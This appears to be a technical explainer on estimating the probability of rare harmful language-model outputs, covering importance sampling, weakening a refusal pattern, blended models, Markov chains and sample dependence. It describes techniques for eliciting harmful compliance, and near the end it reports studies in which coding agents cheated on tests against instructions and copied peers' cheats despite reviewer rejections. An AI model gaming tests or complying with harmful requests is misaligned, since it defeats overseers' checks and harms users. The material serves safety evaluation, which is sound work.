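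Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers, A and B, and p is 0.0001. The table compares three copies of the model, all of which give a harmful answer half the time.

| | Original | Even copy | Uneven copy | Lopsided copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.49999 |
| Probability of B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Weight of A | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |
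| Weight of B | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Samples for a 10% error | 1 million | 100 | 4,000 | 400,000 |

If 52 of 100 samples from the even copy are harmful, the estimate is 52 × 0.0002/100, or 0.000104. With the lopsided copy, a run of 1,000 samples has a 99% chance of never producing B, and the estimate then comes out near 0.00008, a fifth too low. The error calculated from the data would be only about 3%, because every harmful sample in such a run has the same weight.

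Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Write r for the share of the copy's outputs that are harmful, and D for a measure of how unevenly the copy has amplified the different harmful outputs (the chi-square divergence between the original's harmful outputs and the copy's). The square of the relative error is then

(1 − r + D)/(rn).

D is 0 for the even copy, about 20 for the uneven one and about 2,000 for the lopsided one. Modifying the model more strongly raises r, which improves the estimate a lot while r is tiny but very little once r is near one half. D has no upper limit, so modifying the model too strongly makes the estimate worse.

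Long answers make D hard to control. The weight of an output is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences compound. If the copy gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability 1% higher than the original does, the weight of the answer is 1.01^(−500), or about 0.007.

### Estimates for harmful answers

Angell and colleagues build their copy by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusal and weakening it by an adjustable amount. To keep the copy close to the original, they can average the two models' token probabilities at each step, which limits how large any one token's ratio can be. They can also have the copy write only the beginning of an answer and the original finish it, so every later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

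To choose the settings, they try random combinations on a tenth of the prompts and keep the one that best reproduces the harmful outputs found, with each output counted by its weight. They then use that combination for every prompt. On all the models they tested, this combination had a lower error than the other modification strengths they tried.

The method came as close to the reference values as plain sampling did with 10 to 20 times as many samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output. With 500 samples, it also found more prompts with a p above zero than plain sampling did with 1,000.

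The reference values came from the runs of 10,000 plain samples per prompt, and they are imprecise when p is small. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001 with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out every prompt with no harmful output in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, that removes about 257 of the 313 prompts, including all those where a better method is most needed. A prompt with p = 10^−5 has only about a one in ten chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

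The same method works for faults that users don't ask for. Angell and colleagues put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to measure sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, and another 20 to measure hallucination, the invention of facts, including one about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus". Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models. The questions were chosen to provoke these faults. On ordinary questions, the faults would usually be too rare to check the estimates against plain sampling.

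### Following a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri use no weights in their 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sample). They take Qwen 3 4B and a version of it whose refusals have been largely disabled, and blend the two models' raw token scores, with proportion α from the original and 1 − α from the other version. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to α = 1, which is the original model.

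The extrapolation relies on the observation that, once compliance is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If a blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line would give 10^−5 at α = 1. All three measured rates can be estimated with a few thousand samples.

The test used HarmBench prompts on which the original model had not complied in 100 samples. Some of these prompts produced compliance at least once in 100,000 samples, and the rest never did. The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. By this measure, the method matched plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many samples.

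That test measures ranking, so it does not show that the estimates of p are accurate. The score would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but in a version that drew all its samples from the fully disabled model, without the averaging and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable. The result is still useful to an evaluator deciding which prompts to examine more closely.

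### Probabilities far below one in 10,000

In an early study of rare outputs, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (October 2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most probable next token. The model's choice was deterministic, so all the randomness was in the input. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the token and reweights them, performed best among the methods they compared. Yang and colleagues point out that the reference values were noisy because they were based on few hits.

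Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied a method from statistical physics to whole passages. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. The method is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each text is a revision of the one before. Each step cuts the current story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The method always accepts an ending that makes the story harder to read. If the ending makes the story easier, lowering its readability score by d, the method accepts it with probability e^(−bd), where b is the strength of the bias. With b = 0.5, it accepts a fall of two points 37% of the time.

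The chain therefore drifts towards unreadable stories, and reweighting recovers their true frequency. The model's token probabilities cancel out of both the acceptance rule and the weights, so the method needs only finished texts and their scores.

Dorman and colleagues compared the chain with 4.2 million plain samples, giving each method a budget of about 400 million tokens. They could compare the two directly where plain sampling had enough data. Beyond that range, the chain still produced estimates, with much narrower relative error bars. The conference's lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports a probability of one in a hundred trillion for the rarest texts, estimated from 8 million generations, which is too small for plain sampling to confirm. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, and Dorman and colleagues consider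 those estimates likely to be right only to the order of magnitude.

Extreme scores can be misleading. Many of the stories scored as least readable were repetitive nonsense, such as one in which a character's name turned into "ru" repeated more than fifty times. A readability formula counts any very long word as difficult. Similarly, a toxicity classifier can rank a quarrel above a threat.

Yang and colleagues compared the chain with their own method, giving the chain 38% more computing time. Both methods estimated the probability that GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, would produce a particular token among its next ten, a task with known answers.

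| True probability | Yang and colleagues | Markov chain of Dorman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^−4 | 6.2 × 10^−4 | 6.0 × 10^−4 |
| 1.1 × 10^−5 | 7.5 × 10^−6 | 7.4 × 10^−6 |
| 1.8 × 10^−6 | 2.4 × 10^−6 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10^−7 | 9.4 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10^−8 | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 0 |

The chain never produced any of the three rarest tokens. Because it revises one ending at a time, it can get stuck far from the event, and the usual convergence checks may not reveal this. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the chain, because Yang and colleagues ran it with one fixed schedule of biases without tuning it for each token.

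Their own method is importance sampling from a copy of the model that they retrain for each event. Training rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for drifting from the original. The penalty is adjusted whenever the observed importance weights become too uneven. The method needs no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues have to find some harmful outputs before they can choose their settings.

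The known answers come from a shortcut that works for tokens. Yang and colleagues add up the probability that the model gives the token at each position of an ordinary sample, stopping if the token appears. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability that the token appears. By averaging it over about a million samples, they measured a probability of 4 × 10^−9 to within 1%. Counting the samples that contained the token would most likely have found none.

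For tokens with a probability between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in outputs of 50 tokens, the retrained copy needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method reduced computing time more than 800-fold. For common events, training is wasteful. The method took about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling to estimate the 0.26% chance that three ordinary words appear in a given order.

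These experiments show that importance sampling can work for probabilities of one in a billion, but a token is a much simpler target than a harmful answer. The training needs a smooth signal that rises as the event gets closer to happening, and for a token that signal is its probability. When the full event is too complex, Yang and colleagues suggest basing the signal on a necessary step, such as a delete command when the event is an agent deleting important data without permission. In a preliminary test, the error grew as the signal matched the event less closely.

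### What a direct estimate can miss

The importance sampling and Markov chain methods don't assume a tail shape, but they do assume that the altered sampling reaches every important way in which the original model fails. Angell and colleagues print a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B that opens with a warning that making a fake passport is illegal, then lists the steps "for educational purposes". If a copy with weakened refusals went straight to the steps, it would rarely write such answers, and the estimate would leave out most of their probability, much as the estimate from the lopsided copy missed B, which that copy never produced.

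Yang and colleagues stress that researchers cannot detect such a gap from the observed weights, because the missing outputs have no weights. Sampling from several copies of the model, each modified differently, would make a gap less likely but could not rule one out.

Very low estimates are therefore ambiguous. Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 has a p of 5 × 10^−12 for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The model may really be that unlikely to comply, or the copy may have complied in words that the original would hardly ever use, while the original has other ways of complying that never came up. Checking the estimate by plain sampling with a 10% error would take about 20 trillion samples.

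False alarms by the judge can instead make the estimate too high. A refusal is usually less common in the copy than in the original, so its weight is above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 samples, that mistake alone adds more than 0.002 to the estimate, which is over twenty times a true p of 10^−4. People could quickly check the few flagged outputs with the largest weights.

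These methods also differ in the access they require. Importance sampling needs the original model's probability for every token of each sampled output, and both Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also need the weights to build their copies. Pernice and Aranguri need the token scores of two related models. A developer has all of this for its own models, but an outside evaluator of a commercial model usually does not. The Markov chain needs only text from the model, if the evaluator can supply the start of an answer and have the model write the rest. However, it also needs a graded score to guide its search, which a yes-or-no harm label does not provide.

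Eshra and colleagues estimated how often their artificial prompts lead to outputs of at least 20,000 tokens, without access to the model's internals. They raise the length threshold in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts with the longest tenth of outputs and generate variations that stay above that length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning effort, the three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.0003. This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same budget would have found about one prompt that reached 20,000 tokens.

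Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling in four cases where the event was common enough for plain sampling to measure, and the results agreed. However, the method measures how rare the prompts are, not how rare an output is for one prompt. Length also increases gradually, whereas a model that refuses 9,999 times and then complies may show no sign beforehand of getting closer to complying.

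### From single prompts to a forecast

Direct estimates remove the need to extrapolate over repeated samples of one prompt, but they do not cover prompts outside the test. To cover those, an evaluator still needs a model of how p varies across prompts, which can be fitted to the direct estimates. Importance sampling with 500 samples for each of 1,000 test prompts takes half a million samples in total. Plain sampling would take 30 million to estimate p within a factor of ten when p = 10^−4. The evaluator could then fit the Gumbel-tail line of Jones and colleagues to the ten highest direct estimates instead of the fixed-sentence stand-ins.

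The forecast magnifies errors in the estimates. In the earlier example, where the top 0.1% of prompts started at p = 10^−4, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 was 0.002. If the evaluator had measured that level as 10^−3, the forecast would have been 0.03, and with 10^−5 it would have been 0.00007. Choosing the highest estimates also favours prompts whose estimates are too high by chance. Fresh samples for the top ten prompts would correct this, and drawing them is practical because there are so few prompts.

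Direct estimates may help even more at the lower end, where forecasts of ASR@k depend on prompts that never fail in the test. If importance sampling can distinguish a prompt with p = 10^−3 from one with p = 10^−6, the evaluator can average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the test prompts without assuming a beta distribution. The result will be too low if the modified copy misses some kinds of harm. Pernice and Aranguri's straight line can err in the other direction, because it gives every prompt a positive p, including any that can never fail.

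## Independent samples from an unchanging source, and where that fails

Even if p is known exactly, the forecast is right only if all k samples have that same p and no sample influences another. A laboratory test can meet both conditions fairly easily. In deployment they can fail, because people learn, models change and agents read one another's work. Some of these effects make the forecast too high, and others make it too low.

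### When repeated samples are independent

If an evaluator keeps the model, prompt, temperature and serving software fixed, and the sampler uses fresh random numbers for every answer, the answers are independent even if they look alike. A model that refuses 9,999 times in nearly the same words is like a loaded die that almost always lands on the same face, although no roll affects the next.

*When More Sampling Hurts* analyses 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-1B. On a typical problem, the answers were about as varied as a set of 13 different answers that each appear equally often. Yet each problem's success rate barely changed over five sessions. After accounting for the problem's difficulty, the correlation between two attempts in the same session was about 0.0007.

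Samples are not independent if they reuse the same randomness. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested repeated passes through a set of questions for signs of dependence, and found them in every run that shared random seeds or a prompt but in none with independent draws. Independence would also fail if a provider stored an answer and served it again, since a thousand copies of one refusal carry no more information than a single sample.

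Some samplers deliberately make answers differ. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, generate ten answers in parallel and make each token less likely if other answers already use it in the same position. This dependence can raise the chance of at least one success above what the formula for independent samples gives. They prove that if each answer's own chance of success, p, stays the same, coordination can add at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. With ten answers and p = 0.1, independent sampling succeeds at least once 65% of the time. If the answers were coordinated so that exactly one always succeeded, the figure would be 100%. Answers remain independent when the sampler generates each one without using the others.

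### Different prompts in one pool

Samples can be independent for each prompt and still be correlated once an evaluator pools them. Pick a prompt at random and draw two samples for it. If the first is harmful, the prompt is probably one of the more dangerous ones, so the second is more likely to be harmful too. The correlation between the two labels is

ρ = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)],

where m is the average harm rate and Var(p) is the variance of p across prompts. *When More Sampling Hurts* estimates this correlation at 0.41 to 0.61 for correct answers by two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. It can arise even among versions of a single question. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details in templates for mathematics questions and found that a small subset of the values accounted for a large share of the failures.

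For estimating the average harm rate, n samples of one prompt are as informative as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent samples, where ρ is the correlation between samples of the same prompt. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. In the population where one prompt in 10,000 has p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0, ρ is about 0.5, so a million samples of one prompt are about as informative as one sample from each of two randomly drawn prompts.

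Correlation also lowers the chance of at least one harmful output. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves this for *exchangeable* attempts, meaning attempts whose order carries no information. An exchangeable yes-or-no sequence that could continue forever is equivalent, by de Finetti's theorem, to drawing a value of p and then drawing independent samples with that p. Jensen's inequality then applies as it does to prompts with different p, so the independent formula is an upper limit. The shared p may come from a shared prompt or from something that nobody recorded.

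### A hidden shared condition

Suppose a service answers one prompt in batches of 1,000, and all the answers in a batch share some unrecorded condition, such as a faulty filter or a document that the search tool retrieved. The chance p that an answer is harmful averages 0.002 across batches, so a batch contains two harmful answers on average. If p is the same in every batch, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a batch is 86%. If instead one batch in ten has p = 0.02 and the rest have p = 0, that chance is 10%, and each affected batch contains about twenty harmful answers.

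The correlation between two answers in the second case is 0.018, which looks negligible. The table compares that case with two other ways p could vary between batches with the same average and correlation.

| How p varies between batches | Correlation | Chance of any harm in 1,000 samples | Average number of harmful samples when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.002 | 0 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 0.02 in one batch in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.018 | 10% | 20 |
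| Beta distribution | 0.018 | 28% | 7.2 |
| 1 in one batch in 28,000, otherwise 0.00196 | 0.018 | 86% | 2.3 |

A common shortcut replaces k in the independent formula with the effective number of samples, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Here that gives 10% for all three correlated cases, which is right for only one. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* explains that the effective number describes how precisely the samples measure an average, but the chance of no harm depends on how all k samples behave together. Given only the average and the correlation, the paper's bounds allow any value from 9.5% to 100% in this example.

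For rare events, even the correlation of 0.0007 from the mathematics data could matter. If p followed a beta distribution across sessions, with a mean of 0.002 and that correlation, the chance of harm in 1,000 samples would be 78%, compared with 86% for independent samples. Harmful answers may be more or less correlated than correct answers to mathematics problems.

A shared condition mostly delays harm rather than preventing it. In the example where one batch in ten is dangerous, the chance of any harm is 65% after ten batches and over 99% after fifty.

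The more worrying error occurs when the test runs under only one condition. An evaluator who drew 10,000 samples under that one condition would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm. The rule of three would then put the harm rate below 3 in 10,000, when the true average is 20 in 10,000. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists users, incidents, retrieved material, caches and serving routes among the things requests can share, and warns that 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

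### The extremal index

Extreme value theory has its own measure of clustering. Take a threshold so high that k observations contain τ exceedances on average. If the observations are independent and k is large, the chance of no exceedance is e^(−τ). In 1983 Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, studied dependent sequences for which it is instead

e^(−θτ),

and called θ, which lies between 0 and 1, the *extremal index*. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, describe it as one divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster. If each value in a sequence is the largest of three neighbouring random draws, one very large draw appears three times in a row, and θ is 1/3.

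In the example with one dangerous batch in ten, harmful answers come in clusters of about twenty, so θ is about 1/20. Ten batches contain 20 harmful answers on average, or one cluster. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, close to the exact 65%.

Leadbetter showed that if the maximum of independent observations has the limiting distribution G, the maximum of dependent ones has the limit G^θ, provided that θ is above 0. Clustering can therefore change the location and scale of the limit but not its tail index ξ. The highest of k dependent scores behaves like the highest of about θk independent ones. In the earlier example with an exponential tail, the highest of 10,000 scores had a 15% chance of passing 12, and with θ = 1/2 this would fall to 8%. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would overestimate the chance that at least one score passes 12 and underestimate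 how many such scores would arrive together.

Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to θ. If each value in a sequence is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 whether the noise is normal or follows a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Yet under formulas from Buriticá and colleagues, θ for the absolute values is 1 with normal noise and 0.34 with the heavy-tailed noise. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026), a control engineering paper, explains that with heavy-tailed noise a very large shock persists and keeps the next few values high.

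A simple estimate of θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances, as *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) explains. Forty harmful outputs in ten clusters would give an estimate of 0.25. The analyst has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) gives two common methods. The analyst can cut the sequence into fixed blocks or start a new cluster after a long enough run of ordinary values.

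Nobody appears to have published an estimate of θ for language model outputs. Conversation logs have a natural order, so one could try to estimate it, but a deployed model may not meet the theory's conditions. The source must not change over time, and dependence must fade between distant observations, which rules out a hidden condition that lasts for the whole deployment. The theory also doesn't strictly apply to yes-or-no labels. An evaluator can still count how many separate conversations or incidents the harmful outputs came from.

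### People who learn from refusals

A person who gets a refusal can reword the request, so the later attempts are not repeats of the first. Let hᵢ be the chance that attempt i succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the exact chance of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_k).

This formula doesn't require the attempts to be independent, but it does require the values of hᵢ, which a test with fixed prompts does not measure. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 9.5%. If the person learns enough for the chance to rise by 1 in 1,000 with each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%. A forecast that assumes independence is therefore too low for people who learn.

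The main published estimators exclude such people by assumption. Kazdan and colleagues assume independent draws with a fixed probability for each prompt. They say this leaves out jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies and models that reflect on their mistakes or repair code after running it. *When More Sampling Hurts* notes that the earlier power-law work by Schaeffer and colleagues also assumes independent samples for each problem. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

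Blocked accounts cause the opposite error. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and each refusal has a 1% chance of getting the account blocked. An account then has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer before it is blocked, compared with 63% for 10,000 unrestricted attempts. But an attacker who can open 100 accounts is back at 63%, because a block limits the number of attempts per account and doesn't change p. Blocks also distort the provider's data, since the accounts with long histories are the ones that escaped a block, and their requests may be unusually well disguised.

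### Conversations and agents with memory

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt. An agent may also carry notes or files from one task to the next. One mistake can then lead to others, and the samples no longer come from an unchanging source, even if the model's weights are frozen.

*World Model Science* (2026) compares agents' errors in a retail task with a process in which errors occur independently at the same average rate. The independent process produced less clustering and fewer large bursts than the agents did. A two-state model, in which an agent tends to stay in its current state, reproduced more of this pattern.

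Suppose an agent goes off course at random and makes a harmful error at every step until it recovers, and these episodes last ten steps on average. If 0.2% of all steps are harmful, 1,000 steps contain an average of two harmful steps but only 0.2 episodes. The chance of any harm is then about 18%, so a forecast that assumes independent errors overestimates it at 86%. The forecast can also underestimate the risk, if the evaluator measured p only on the first turn of fresh conversations and later turns are more dangerous.

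An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how far a bad example carries over within a conversation. Agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but they could pass one faulty test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. After seeing a teammate cheat successfully on an earlier problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new one, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

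### Agents that copy one another

Vaid mainly studied how cheating spreads between agents. Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of those working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it did the same.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the previous code of six neighbours. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Once cheating began to spread, the split between these two groups was no longer random, but other experiments in the paper controlled what each agent saw and also found strong copying.

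When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. In a separate experiment with large teams and an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. An evaluator who applied that rate to the network would expect two or three cheaters among the 191.

Copying affects the number of failures more than the chance of at least one, because some agent has to cheat before others can copy it. If evaluators know how often agents cheat without seeing an example, they can calculate the chance of at least one cheat from that rate, and a forecast that ignores copying will be wrong only about the number of cheats. If they instead use the overall rate from a network where copying was common, they will overstate the chance that a new network contains any cheating.

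The rate at which agents cheat without having seen an example can also depend on the setting. In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Testing single agents without that sentence would not reveal the increase. If agents' first choices are independent, the chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 cheats is 69% when the rate per agent is 7%, and 99.8% when it is 33%.

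Catching a harmful output may not stop its influence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better in the networks, where they held the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds.

The effect varies greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cascades start in ordinary use.

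### Model updates and unfamiliar users

An update gives every prompt a new p. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends treating any change to the model, the prompt or the serving system as a new configuration. If a deployment draws k₁ samples from a version with harm probability p₁ and k₂ from a version with p₂, the chance of any harm is about

1 − e^(−k₁p₁ − k₂p₂).

The worst version can account for most of this sum. In the earlier example, a service receives a million requests a day and p is one in a million. If p rises to 1 in 10,000 for a single day, that day produces about 100 harmful outputs, more than three times as many as the other 29 days of the month combined. An update can also make a model safer, so one can't know the direction of the error in advance.

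Updates also weaken any claim that some prompts never produce a harmful response. If each version has p = 0 for a fifth of prompts, and which prompts are safe is independent from version to version, only 0.8% of prompts are safe in three successive versions. In practice the safe sets probably overlap a good deal, because different versions tend to refuse the same requests.

The prompts people send can also change. In their Gumbel-tail forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but note that a trial can't capture later changes, such as people using a more capable model for new purposes.

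A change in how often known prompts occur is fairly easy to correct for. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the average harm rate can be at most ten times higher. In the earlier Gumbel-tail example, the forecast for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts was p = 0.002. If all the prompts in the dangerous tail became ten times as common, it would rise to 0.017, the forecast for 100,000 prompts. No such correction exists for a kind of prompt missing from the test. Omitting dangerous prompts makes the forecast too low, and a test full of deliberate attacks can make it too high for ordinary users.

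### Checks an evaluator can run

Most checks require more than a list of harm labels. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends keeping the order of requests, the boundaries between conversations, the rules for resetting them, and identifiers for shared services, as far as privacy allows. It lists several statistical methods for grouped data but says none suits every kind of dependence.

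With those records, an evaluator can divide the samples for one prompt into sessions and compare the variance in the number of harmful answers per session with the variance expected if the samples were independent. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* makes this comparison for the number of correct answers per pass through a set of questions. Over 12 runs, the variance was between 0.61 and 1.09 times the expected value, with no significant excess. In the example with one dangerous batch in ten, it would be about 19 times the expected value. The samples have to cover enough different conditions, because even 20 batches have a 12% chance of including no dangerous one.

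Another check is whether adjacent samples agree more often than distant ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies it to coding problems that language models attempted five times each. Among problems with mixed results, adjacent runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, so there was no sign that adjacent runs were more alike. The paper warns that the run numbers may not reflect the order in which the provider generated the answers. The check also can't detect slow drift over several hours, or a stored answer that the provider serves every time.

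An evaluator can check for learning by calculating the share of still unbroken requests that break at each attempt. If every request has a fixed p, this share can only fall, apart from sampling noise, because the easiest requests break first. Under the beta-binomial model, the share at attempt i is α/(α + β + i − 1). A clear rise would be strong evidence that attackers are learning or that the model has changed. A fall does not rule out learning, because the loss of the easy requests can hide it.

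The most direct check is to forecast from a small number of samples and compare the forecast with held-out results at a much larger k. How the evaluator separates the two sets affects what this check can detect. Kazdan and colleagues shuffle the recorded attempts before choosing the small sample, so any drift over time would affect both sets equally. Jones and colleagues take their test and deployment sets from the same pool of generated prompts. These comparisons are good tests of the assumed tail shape, but they can't reveal a failure of independence over time or a change in users.

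To test for those, an evaluator would have to hold out whole days, accounts or model versions and forecast them from earlier ones. Agents that share a record should stay on the same side of the split, or the test set would contain copies of the held-out failures. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest p seen so far. This would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in the prompts, but the first one would still have to rely on pre-release data.
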